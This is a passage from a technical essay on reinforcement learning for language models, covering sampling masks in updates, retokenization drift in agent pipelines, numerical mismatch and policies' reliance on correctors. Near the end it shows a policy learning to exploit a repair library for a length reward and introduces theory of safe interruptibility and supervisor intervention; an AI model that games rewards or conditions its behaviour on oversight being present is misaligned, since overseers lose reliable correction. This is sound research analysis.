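In the earlier example the policy wrote A (valid and right) with probability 0.1, B (the version with the stray comma) with 0.6 and C (valid and wrong) with 0.3. Suppose a mask now blocks B. The valid mass is 0.4, so the sampler draws A with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and C with probability 0.75, and the average reward is 0.25. The expected changes in the logits are:

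| Logit | Mask kept | Dropped, no baseline | Dropped, baseline 0.25 | Dropped, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1875 | +0.225 | +0.1875 | +0.15 |
| B | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| C | −0.1875 | −0.075 | −0.1875 | −0.30 |

If the mask is kept, the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the samples and the log-probabilities come from the same distribution. If the mask is dropped, the gradient of $\log Z$, (+0.15, −0.6, +0.45), is multiplied by the average advantage and added to the first column. Without a baseline, the average advantage is 0.25, so B's logit falls by 0.15. With a baseline of 0.5, the average advantage is −0.25, so B's logit rises by 0.15, even though B was never sampled or scored. A baseline equal to the average reward makes the extra term zero, so the two updates agree.

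The second column is exactly 2.5 times the raw-scoring update (+0.09, −0.06 and −0.03), so multiplying it by an importance weight of 0.4, the ratio of the unrestricted probability to the masked one, gives the raw-scoring update. As with substitution, this works only without a baseline, because the weight is the same for every allowed token at a given step and can shrink the extra term but not remove it.

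### Why the two updates separate again

The choice of probabilities can still matter in GRPO, although the last calculation might suggest otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes the average advantage zero over whole answers but not at each of the many decisions within an answer.

In the two-decision version of the example, the policy writes the right numbers with probability 0.7 and is then six times as likely to write a comma as the closing bracket. If the schema limits the list to three items, the mask blocks that comma and forces the bracket. Every answer with the right numbers now earns 1, which gives the bracket an advantage of +0.3 over a baseline of 0.7. If the update uses the masked probabilities, the forced bracket has probability 1 and no gradient, so the unrestricted policy is still more likely to write the comma. Using the unmasked probabilities instead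 raises the bracket's logit by 0.7 × 0.3 × 6/7 = 0.18. Substitution with the same baseline gives the same increase, because the mask makes the correction during generation that the repair library would make afterward.

Now suppose the policy has the same tendency after wrong numbers. The advantage is then −0.7, and the bracket's logit changes by 0.3 × (−0.7) × 6/7 = −0.18. The policy learns to close correct lists properly and to put a stray comma in wrong ones. If both situations shared one logit, the two changes would cancel.

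With separate logits, however, the two changes do not stay equal during training. The gradient on a forced token's logit is one minus its unrestricted probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes more likely and grows as it becomes less likely. Suppose that, without the mask, the policy would close both kinds of list correctly 90% of the time, both are equally common, and their advantages stay equal in size and opposite in sign. By the time training has cut the rate for wrong lists to 50%, it has raised the rate for right lists only to 95%. After twice as many small steps, the rates are about 0.01% and 97%. Because the mask keeps every output valid, a developer would notice the change only by logging the valid mass.

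Answer length adds another imbalance. Suppose a group contains two right answers of 100 tokens, each with an advantage of +0.5, and two wrong answers of 300 tokens, each with −0.5. The advantages sum to zero across the answers, but if the loss counts every token equally, the average advantage per token is (100 − 300)/800 = −0.25. Dropping the mask then pushes the valid mass down on average, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

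### What happened in training

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, tested this with a different kind of mask, which many developers use to sample only from the most likely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both truncate the model's distribution and rescale what remains, as a grammar does, so the identity above also applies to them.

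The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The sampler kept the top 20 tokens and then the top 95% of their probability. The model started at 45.8% on problems held out from training, and the runs differed in the probabilities and advantages that the update used:

| Update | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|
| Mask dropped, group average as baseline | 28.1% at step 25, 0% at step 50 |
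| Mask dropped, average advantage per token set to zero | 55.7% at step 25, 23.0% at step 50 |
| Mask kept | 69.2% at step 100 |

In the first two runs, the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, exploded. Setting the average advantage to zero delayed the explosion by 17 or 18 steps but didn't prevent it, because wrong answers passed through positions where the model was less confident and truncation removed more probability. The updates that pushed probability away from the allowed tokens fell on those positions, and they grew as the model became less certain there. When the team turned truncation off and kept the average advantage at zero, accuracy reached 68% to 71%, so the mismatch was the cause.

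Importance weights removed only about 2% of the effect, measured as the gap in entropy between two ways of treating overlong answers. They changed little because they multiply by the valid mass left after truncation, which averaged 0.99. Taking four PPO steps on each batch made the gap about seven times as large.

Recalculating the baseline at every step so that the estimated effects on entropy cancel also kept training stable without the mask, and final accuracy was about the same as with the mask. But this method needs the same information about the allowed tokens as keeping the mask does, and it cancels the effect only on average.

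A 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern over ten steps. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% when the update dropped the mask and rose to 84.2% when the update kept it. Both runs started from a model already trained for 20 steps without the mask in the update, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

These experiments are probably better evidence for the direction of the problem with grammars than for its size. Top-p sampling at 0.95 never blocks more than 5% of the probability, while a grammar can block a token that has most of it. But a model that has learned its format puts nearly all its probability on valid tokens at most steps, and there the choice of probabilities makes no difference. Wang and colleagues prove which way entropy moves when a sampler favours likely tokens, but a grammar doesn't restrict tokens by likelihood, so that result doesn't carry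 over.

### Systems that keep the mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the company DeepSeek, calls this practice "Keep Sampling Mask". The sampler uses top-p and top-k truncation so that very unlikely tokens don't become training targets. It saves the list of allowed tokens at each step, and the training software applies the same list to the current policy before computing probabilities.

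DeepSeek's reason is that its training takes several steps per batch and so relies on importance weights. Each weight compares two policies, which cover different sets of tokens if only the sampling policy has a mask.

In the three-answer example, suppose the sampler reports masked probabilities and the training code computes unmasked ones. Before any update, the ratio is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for A and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 for C, when both should be 1. With a typical PPO band of 0.8 to 1.2, C's ratio is already below the band, so PPO does not lower C's probability at all, and A gets only 40% of its increase. If the sampler instead reports unmasked probabilities, the ratio is 1, which hides the mismatch without removing it. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM reports probabilities from before truncation by default.

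*DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the mismatch destabilizes training and that top-p sampling with saved masks keeps the model from drifting between languages. Its description of the method includes no figures for either claim and no run without the masks. The experiments above provided the controlled comparison almost a year later.

*Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) applies the same principle to a speech model. Luna-TTS, from VUI Labs, turns text into speech by filling in a grid of audio tokens over several rounds. When reinforcement learning replays a recorded generation, the software applies the same validity constraints and sampling adjustments that the decoder used. The report's reason is that probability ratios from the unadjusted model may not describe the distribution that produced the speech. Keeping the constraints has little downside here because the product uses the same decoder.

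Another way to avoid the mismatch is to sample without restrictions. *Stale but Stable* (2026) does this in its own experiments by turning truncation off. It also gives the formula for replaying a saved mask, which sets the logits of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, and names Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a model trained with this method. Removing the restriction is easy with top-p sampling, but removing a grammar constraint allows invalid outputs again.

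With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens and one bit for each, a saved mask takes about 19 kilobytes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 19 megabytes. A top-20 sampler can save just the 20 token IDs at each step. The training software can rebuild a grammar mask by running the parser again, because the mask depends only on the text. A truncation mask is harder to rebuild exactly because it depends on the model's probabilities, which can differ slightly between the sampling and training software. When Wang and colleagues recomputed their masks, the sampled token fell outside the new mask about 0.06% of the time.

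A survey of training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes found 55 entries that disclose how outputs are sampled. In seven of these, the update uses different probabilities from those used in sampling, without correcting for the mismatch.

### GrammarRL drops the mask

GrammarRL, the method from Tuccio and colleagues, is the clearest example of an update that uses unmasked probabilities. It applies a grammar only to generate candidates and computes every probability in the rewards and the loss without the mask. Tuccio and colleagues argue that rescaling the probabilities over the allowed tokens hides how unlikely a text was. If the grammar allows only one token, that token has a masked probability of 1, even if the model assigned it a probability near zero before masking.

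The method needs no labelled answers. For each input $x$ it collects four valid candidates, three of them sampled and one from *beam search*, which extends several promising partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable result. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate in two directions. The direct reward is high if the output is likely given the input, and the reverse reward is high if the input is likely given the output. Each candidate's advantage $A_i$ is its combined reward minus the average of the other three, and the loss is

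$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big[\beta\,\ell(y_i) - A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.02$. As in the discussion of DPO, $\ell(y_i)$ is the rise in the candidate's log-probability over the reference model, which here is the frozen copy. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in sign language), sorting scientific abstracts into a hierarchy of topics, and extracting names. Compared with the untrained model under the same grammar, scores rose by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain was on glosses with the smallest model, where BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.342 to 0.570.

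Training with only the direct reward or only the reverse reward could make the model worse than no training. On topics, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.384 before training, 0.288 with the direct reward alone and 0.309 with the reverse reward alone. On names, the reverse reward alone cut the largest model's score from 0.752 to 0.597. With the direct reward alone, the smallest model left empty 24% of the name fields that should have had an entry, compared with 9% before training. An empty field is valid and likely, so the direct reward favours it even when it is wrong.

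None of these runs applied the mask when computing probabilities for the update, so the gains show that training under a grammar can work, but not whether the update should use masked or unmasked probabilities. Every test also used the grammar, and the paper reports no validity rate without it.

The argument for unmasked probabilities is also much stronger for the reward than for the update. In one example, the untrained model starts a translation with THE, with probability 0.82. The grammar doesn't allow THE as a gloss, only longer glosses that begin with those letters, so the model ends up with THEREFORE-DESC, through tokens to which it gives almost no probability. If the reward uses unmasked probabilities, this strange output rightly gets a low probability.

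Updating with probabilities computed without the grammar mask puts the correction in the wrong place. For an output with an advantage of −1, such an update lowers the logit of THE by only 0.18 but lowers that of each nearly impossible token by almost 1. With the mask, a token that the grammar forced gets no gradient, so the update falls on earlier choices such as THE, where the model still had an alternative. A developer can score candidates without the mask and still update the policy with it.

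As printed, the KL term in the loss also doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model. The reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it disappears when the training code differentiates the loss, leaving $-(A_i - \beta)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The term thus only subtracts 0.02 from every advantage. This would have no average effect with samples from the unrestricted policy, but with masked samples it slightly lowers the valid mass. In the three-answer example, it would raise B's logit by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The effect is small next to typical advantages, and the code may implement the penalty differently, for instance by subtracting it from the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses an estimate of the divergence whose gradient does depend on the reference model.

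### Earlier evidence from games

This problem arose in game-playing agents before it arose in language models, because most moves in a strategy game are illegal at any given moment. Huang and Ontañón used PPO to train agents to harvest resources in a simplified strategy game. A random choice of unit is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. Their mask excluded invalid units but did not cover every detail of a move.

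Two of the training methods they compared sampled moves with the mask. One also kept it in the update, and the other dropped it there, a version that the paper calls naive masking. In the table, the return is the average reward per game at the end, and the time is the share of the training run that the agent needed to reach a return of 40:

| Map | Return, mask kept | Return, mask dropped | Time, mask kept | Time, mask dropped |
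|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 14% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 31% |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18% | 49% |

Dropping the mask did no harm on the small maps, and on the smallest one the agent learned to cross the map for more resources. As the share of invalid moves grew, the agent became much slower and its policy changed far more from one update to the next, as measured by KL divergence. The valid-mass term probably explains this, because it is largest when the mask blocks nearly every move.

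Agents trained without any mask did much worse. When penalized for invalid moves, they solved the smallest map at some penalty sizes but averaged a return of 1 or less on every larger map.

The drawback of keeping the mask was that agents performed worse when it was removed after training. The return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agent picked an invalid unit about 150 times per game. Huang and Ontañón were encouraged, judging that the agents still behaved usefully to some extent.

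Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much larger loss. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, their largest network averaged 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. They attribute this to the network's internal representation. When the mask is kept, nothing teaches the network to distinguish situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't, so it represents them almost alike. Rewarding an action where it is valid can then make it more likely where it is blocked. In the JSON example, reinforcing the commas after the 1 and the 2 could also make the one after the 3 more likely.

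An agent that learns about invalid actions through the reward can also learn to avoid those actions where they are valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained an agent without a mask, it learned early that trying to descend was useless, because it was rarely standing on a staircase. Within 50 million frames, its probability of descending when it did reach a staircase had fallen from 2.3% to below 0.01%. Dropping the mask from the update might suppress tokens in the same way, since each rewarded answer lowers the probability of the tokens that the grammar blocked while the answer was being generated.

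The proposed solution keeps the mask and adds a separate loss that trains the network to predict which actions are valid. An agent trained this way scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions as the mask, close to the 43.9 of the agent trained without a mask.

A language-model developer could also keep the mask and add a bonus of $\lambda \log Z_t$ at every step, which is just as direct. In the three-answer example, $\lambda = 0.25$ gives the same update as dropping the mask without a baseline. But the bonus always raises the probability of valid tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong, while the extra term from dropping the mask changes sign with the advantage.

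### An experiment that would settle it

Neither Huang and Ontañón nor Tuccio and colleagues tested the most informative case, which is a policy trained with the mask dropped and then run without one. A decisive experiment would start from one model that writes valid output perhaps half the time without help. It would use a complete grammar that leaves room for reasoning, so that faults in the grammar don't obscure the result, and train four versions on the same prompts:

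1. masked sampling, mask kept in the update;
2. masked sampling, mask dropped;
3. masked sampling, mask kept, with the bonus for valid mass;
4. unrestricted sampling with raw scoring.

Each version needs several random seeds. Each also needs at least a few hundred steps, because Wang and colleagues' runs with an average advantage of zero looked healthy for the first 25. The second version should also be run with several baselines, since its treatment of blocked tokens depends on them. Throughout training, the developer would log the valid mass separately for right and wrong answers. At the end, the developer would give every version the same test with the grammar on and with it off, under both strict and lenient scoring.

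Based on the calculations, keeping the mask should do at least as well as dropping it when the grammar is on, but should improve validity little when the grammar is off. Dropping the mask should raise the valid mass in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. If the version with the bonus matches or beats dropping the mask on both tests, there is no good reason left to drop the mask from the update.

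## How re-encoding text credits the model with tokens it never sampled

Whether to keep a mask in the update is a deliberate choice. A training pipeline can also compute probabilities for the wrong tokens by accident, because it has turned the model's output into text and back. This happens mostly with agents, which call tools and continue from the results. Between one model call and the next, an agent's output typically goes through four conversions:

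1. The serving software decodes the sampled tokens to text.
2. A parser turns any tool call in the text into a data object. The *harness*, the program that runs the tools and assembles the prompts, executes the call and adds the result to a list of messages.
3. A *chat template* renders the whole list as one string, with markers that separate the speakers.
4. The tokenizer encodes that string for the next call, and often once more for training.

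If training uses the re-encoded version, it assigns the reward to a token sequence that the policy never sampled. A developer who trains on corrected text applies the substitution rule deliberately, but here the substitution happens without anyone deciding that the new version is better. It is hard to notice because the reward is unchanged and the text may look identical. In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with the team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, gave the problem its name.

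### How the tokens change

The smallest change affects only the tokens and leaves the text the same. A tokenizer always encodes a given string the same way, but several token sequences can decode to that string. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a guide to the training framework Miles, gives the example of a model that samples `Hel` and then `lo`. The decoded text is "Hello", which the tokenizer encodes as the single token `Hello`. In vLLM's example, re-encoding turns `H` and `AVING` into `HAV` and `ING`, which changes the tokens but not how many there are.

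Tool calls change more visibly. Suppose the model writes `{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`. The parser stores the content but not the spacing, and the template writes it back as `{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a library for converting between messages and tokens, notes that fields may also be reordered, so a call that gave `cmd` before `timeout` may come back with `timeout` first. It also describes a `false` that came back as `False`, which is how Python writes it.

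Some parsers also repair the tool call. If the list with the stray comma were a tool argument, such a parser would delete the comma, and training would use the clean list. vLLM warns that this hides the model's errors, so training can't correct them. Prime Intellect found a repair function in the coding agent opencode that could change the tool name `Bash` to `bash`.

Templates also add and remove whitespace. Qwen3 stops generating at the marker that ends its turn, but its template puts a newline after that marker. A template may also trim blank lines that the model generated around its reasoning.

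By default, the chat templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete all reasoning before the latest user message, which saves space in an ordinary chat. But the Terminus-2 harness sends terminal output as user messages. If the model reasons and then runs `ls`, the template deletes that reasoning from the history when the file list arrives.

The largest change is *compaction*. When a conversation nears the length limit, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace dozens of turns with a short summary.

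Deleting or compacting parts of the history does no harm by itself, because the model generates its next answer from the shortened history. The error comes from treating the final list of messages as a record of the whole run. In that list, an early answer may be missing its reasoning, or a later answer may follow a history that the model did not have when it generated that answer.

### What happens to the update

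Suppose the policy gives `Hello` a probability of 0.9 and `Hel` a probability of 0.02, and the sampler draws `Hel`. With an advantage of 1 and a separate logit for each token, the correct update raises the logit of `Hel` by 0.98 and lowers that of `Hello` by 0.9. After re-encoding, the update raises `Hello` by 0.1 and lowers `Hel` by 0.02, so both logits move in the wrong direction.

A changed token early in a run also alters the probabilities that training computes for every later token, even those that re-encoding leaves unchanged.

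Re-encoding can make importance weights extreme. Suppose the serving software recorded a probability of 0.002 for `H`, and the training software computes 0.4 for `HAV` at the same position. The ratio is 200, although the policy has not changed. Computing both probabilities from the re-encoded text only hides the error, as it does with repaired text. If re-encoding changes the number of tokens, the two lists of probabilities no longer line up. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training code that eventually crashes because of this mismatch.

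vLLM states that importance weights for individual tokens cannot correct the drift. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, prove a version of this for a very simple model. Take the four strings `aa`, `ab`, `ba` and `bb`. One policy writes each string as a single token and another writes one character at a time, and both start with the same probabilities. Now train each on the sample `ab`.

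In the whole-string policy, a step of size $\lambda$ lowers the logit of every other string by $\lambda$ times its probability. The balance between `ba` and `bb` therefore shifts:

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\big(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\big)$$

If the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$, the change is −0.2. The character-by-character policy has separate logits for what follows `b`, and training on `ab` doesn't alter them, so its change is zero whatever the weights. Unless `ba` and `bb` are equally likely, the two policies can agree only if neither is updated. The proof doesn't extend to real networks, where all contexts share parameters.

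### How often it happens and how much it matters

The practical guides make some claims without measurements to support them. vLLM attributes unstable training to the drift, but it hedges this explanation with "possibly because" and gives no rates or training curves. Hugging Face describes occasional spikes in the loss without showing any. LMSYS explains the mechanisms with examples but also reports no rates.

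Dong and Qin supply the missing rates for the mildest case, in which the text stays the same. They decoded and re-encoded 2,048 sampled answers for each combination of model and task, and counted the answers whose tokens changed, in percent:

| Model | Three-digit addition | School mathematics (GSM8K) | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
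| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Affected answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Most changes merged tokens that the model had sampled separately, such as `Hel` and `lo`.

Changes to the text itself are probably far more common in agent runs. Dong and Qin constructed a few test cases in which reapplying the chat template preserved the text in two of six conversations, and writing a parsed tool call back out as text preserved it in none of nine. These tests show how easily the text changes, but they are weak evidence of how often it changes in a real pipeline.

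Dong and Qin tested how sensitive an update is to tokenization. They split some tokens in two without changing the text, trained on both versions from the same starting point, and measured the distance between the two updates. They compared this with how far the update moved when they replaced the batch of eight answers with a different one. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.56 times as far as changing the batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.95 times as far. Splits near the start of an answer had more effect than splits near the end.

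The differences also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a run instead of averaging out. But even the smallest share of tokens the intervention split, 3%, is nearly 40 times the highest rate in the audit. The intervention also splits tokens, whereas real re-encoding mostly merges them.

Eighteen pairs of complete training runs used a fixed set of answers. In each pair, one run trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version in which a tenth of the tokens were split. The run on the sampled tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the effect on accuracy could be zero. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

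Reports from agent training describe larger effects. *AT²PO* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions with a search tool, describes attempts to reproduce Tree-GRPO, an earlier method whose code re-encodes the whole conversation before each update. With Qwen3 models, training often collapsed very early. Keeping the sampled tokens stopped the collapse in a comparison on Qwen3-4B. When He and Xie trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, their run without the original tokens collapsed before step 50.

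Neither report gives the share of tokens that changed. If it were as low as in the audit, a collapse would be surprising. Re-encoding may change many more tokens in long runs with tool calls, or the faulty pipelines may have had a related bug, such as treating some of a tool's output as the model's own. The evidence is strong enough to justify fixing the problem, especially since the fix takes little effort, but it doesn't establish how often re-encoding ruins a run.

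### Token in, token out

The remedy is to keep the sampled token IDs from start to finish, an approach that developers call *token in, token out*. By LMSYS's definition, a run satisfies it if the prompt and response of each call, taken together, form an exact prefix of the next call's prompt. Hugging Face reduces this to one rule: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". In practice:

1. The serving software returns the sampled token IDs, and the pipeline appends them to a running record.
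2. The pipeline decodes a copy to find the tool call. It uses this copy only to run the tool.
3. To add the tool's result, it renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool message, and appends only the tokens that make up the difference.
4. It marks which tokens the policy sampled. The update applies to those tokens, and the rest serve as context.

The harness can still repair a tool call before running it. In the stray-comma example, the tool receives the clean list while the record keeps the comma, so the developer can decide separately whether to penalize the mistake.

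vLLM added an option to return token IDs in version 0.10.2, and other systems build the record into their infrastructure. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores each call's tokens together with their log-probabilities. *ProRL Agent* (2026) encodes only new messages, such as tool results. *Polar* (2026) works with existing harnesses that handle only text, by copying the sampled tokens from the serving software's responses.

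An unbroken record also saves computation, because the trainer can process the whole run as one sequence. Prime Intellect gives the example of a run with five turns of equal length. Processing it as one sequence takes five units of work. If the prefix breaks at every turn, the trainer must reprocess the earlier turns each time, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units.

### Where keeping the tokens is not enough

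If truncation ends the run, the record stops there and Hugging Face sees nothing to repair. But if the conversation continues, the truncated turn is missing the marker that normally closes it. An earlier version of Prime Intellect's software handled this by re-rendering the full list of messages, which brought back the drift. Its current library adds the missing marker and excludes it from the update.

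Rewritten histories are harder to handle because, after a compaction, the next prompt no longer begins with the earlier tokens, so no single sequence can represent the run. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a run of tens of thousands of tokens, that may leave only a few hundred for training.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that a trainer can treat every model call as its own sample, with exactly the prompt that the model received. This is correct at the token level but repeats a lot of computation, so their framework joins two calls when the tokens match exactly and otherwise starts a new sample.

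They also warn against putting the originally sampled tokens back into a later prompt whenever the text matches, as some frameworks do. If the model generated its next answer from the re-encoded tokens, this replacement removes the old mismatch but creates a new one, because the prompt is no longer the one the model was given.

Splitting a run into several samples can distort the baseline. Suppose one run succeeds with a reward of 1 and is split into three samples, while another fails with a reward of 0 and remains one sample. The average reward is 0.5 over runs but 0.75 over samples. Using the sample average lowers the successful run's advantage from +0.5 to +0.25 and the failed run's from −0.5 to −0.75, only because the successful run was split.

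In their training of a coding agent, 36% of runs remained a single sample, and runs averaged 2.4 samples each. These figures reflect every kind of break, including summaries and sub-agents, so they don't measure the rate of re-encoding errors. Computing advantages per run and giving each run equal weight in the loss raised the best validation score from 35.0% to 38.2%. Changing only the advantages lowered it to 33.1%.

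Step 3 of the procedure fails if adding a tool message changes how the template renders earlier text. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and only Qwen3 failed. Its template puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant turn and removes it once another message follows. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

But the test covers only tool messages, so a harness that sends terminal output as user messages can still cause the template to delete reasoning. Miles therefore ships modified templates that keep the reasoning, and has the developer declare which kinds of message the harness will add.

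Even perfectly recorded tokens can differ from what the model receives after deployment. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or trailing space in the production template can significantly degrade a model trained on stored tokens. After each generation step, the software it describes renders the conversation with the production template, inserts the raw output unchanged, and checks that the result matches the stored text exactly.

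### When the tokens match but the probabilities differ

Keeping the tokens does not fix *numerical mismatch*, the earlier problem in which serving and training software give the same tokens different probabilities. The two programs organize their calculations differently, and because computers round the results of arithmetic, adding numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Saving the sampling mask doesn't help, because the probabilities differ even when nothing is masked.

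The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, after which the two programs use different parts of the network.

Most tokens have nearly the same probability in the serving software and the training software, but a few differ widely. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the serving software and as low as 0.01 in the training software, while other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001. It found that a single token with such a large gap was often enough to trigger a collapse.

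*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a serving program, VeXact, whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. It then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics using either VeXact or vLLM. With vLLM, the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.534.

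PPO's importance weight did not prevent this in GRPO runs with a smaller model. The training reward eventually collapsed to near zero when the training software recomputed the old probabilities, and fell to about 0.4 when it used the serving software's values. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Capping each token's correction weight and discarding answers with a large total mismatch came close to the VeXact result.

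Such weights make sense here because both probabilities belong to the same token. The obvious correction multiplies each token's update by $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the training software's probability and $q$ the serving software's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite this weight as

$$k = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

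where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. Suppose the training software's odds are nine times the serving software's, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 9$. If $q$ is 0.5, then $p$ is 0.9 and the weight is 1.8. If $q$ is 0.01, then $p$ is about 0.083 and the weight is 8.3. The same disagreement thus has a much larger effect on unlikely tokens.

In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a handful of tokens can dominate an exactly weighted update. A fixed cap on $k$ controls this but falls mainly on unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues instead cap $e^{\varepsilon}$ at 3.3, which reduces the two weights above to 1.2 and 3.1. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with each correction. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

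| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap on the weight | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Dropping tokens with extreme weights | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap on $e^{\varepsilon}$ | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last method did best on all three models, but its lead over dropping extreme tokens is not much larger than the variation between random seeds. No uncorrected run ended below its untrained model on average, so numerical mismatch doesn't always cause a collapse.

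Agents built on mixture-of-experts models can have both problems at once. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent to work in a terminal, with more than 300 tool calls in some tasks. They kept the sampled tokens, recorded which experts the serving software used, and made the training software use the same ones. Together, these changes reduced the log-probability gap between the two programs from 0.021 to 0.013. The remaining gap can't come from re-encoding, because the tokens in the update now exactly match the sampled ones.

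## Does the policy come to depend on the correction?

A policy trained with a repair step can end up working only while that step is running, even if the pipeline keeps every sampled token and matches every probability. But developers replace parsers, move agents to new harnesses, and publish models for people who use neither the original parser nor the original harness. How well the policy works after such a change depends on what it learned while training with the *corrector*, meaning any software that changes its output, such as a repair library, a mask or a rewriter. The policy may have ignored the corrector, come to rely on it, or learned to avoid it.

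Dependence can mean that the score falls when the corrector is gone, or that the policy needs correcting more often than it used to. The earlier three-answer JSON example shows that these can come apart. The trained rows use the optimum with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$:

| Policy | Right with repair | Right without repair | Right answers that need repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 86% |
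| After repaired scoring | 95% | 14% | 86% |
| After raw scoring | 82% | 45% | 45% |

Repaired scoring widens the gap between the first two columns from 60 to 81 points. Most of the policy's improvement appears only when its outputs are run through the repair library, although the outputs themselves have not become sloppier.

A policy can also become sloppier if sloppy output earns a higher reward. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each token to discourage rambling, and leaving out the final bracket and brace saves two tokens. The library adds them back without a penalty. In a group where every answer is right and half omit the closing marks, the rewards differ by only 0.002, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Training would then teach the policy to stop closing its JSON.

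### The theory of modified actions

The theory began with Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. As Langlois and Everitt summarize it, the paper showed that some learning algorithms ignore such interruptions and others do not. Their framework extends this to almost any change to an agent's actions. One of their motives was that a policy should not learn to rely on a supervisor who steps in during training but will be absent after deployment.

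They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In each state $s$ the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, which earns a reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to a new state $s'$. A *modified-action* Markov decision process adds one more ingredient:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

The *virtual policy* $\pi$ describes what the agent chooses. The *empirical policy* $P_A$ is the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This definition covers masks, damaged motors, and even a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting it act.

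Several learning objectives that would otherwise lead to the same best policy lead to different ones when there are modifications. *Reward maximization* selects policies only by how much reward they receive. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants and move towards the successful ones. Since the reward comes after the modification, the best policy under this objective fully accounts for it.

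Other algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after executing $a$ in $s$, and then choose the action with the highest value. Future rewards count a little less, by a factor $\gamma$:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s', a')\big]$$

The algorithms differ in the next action, $a'$, that they put into this formula:

- *Q-learning* uses the best action in the next state.
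- *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the policy.
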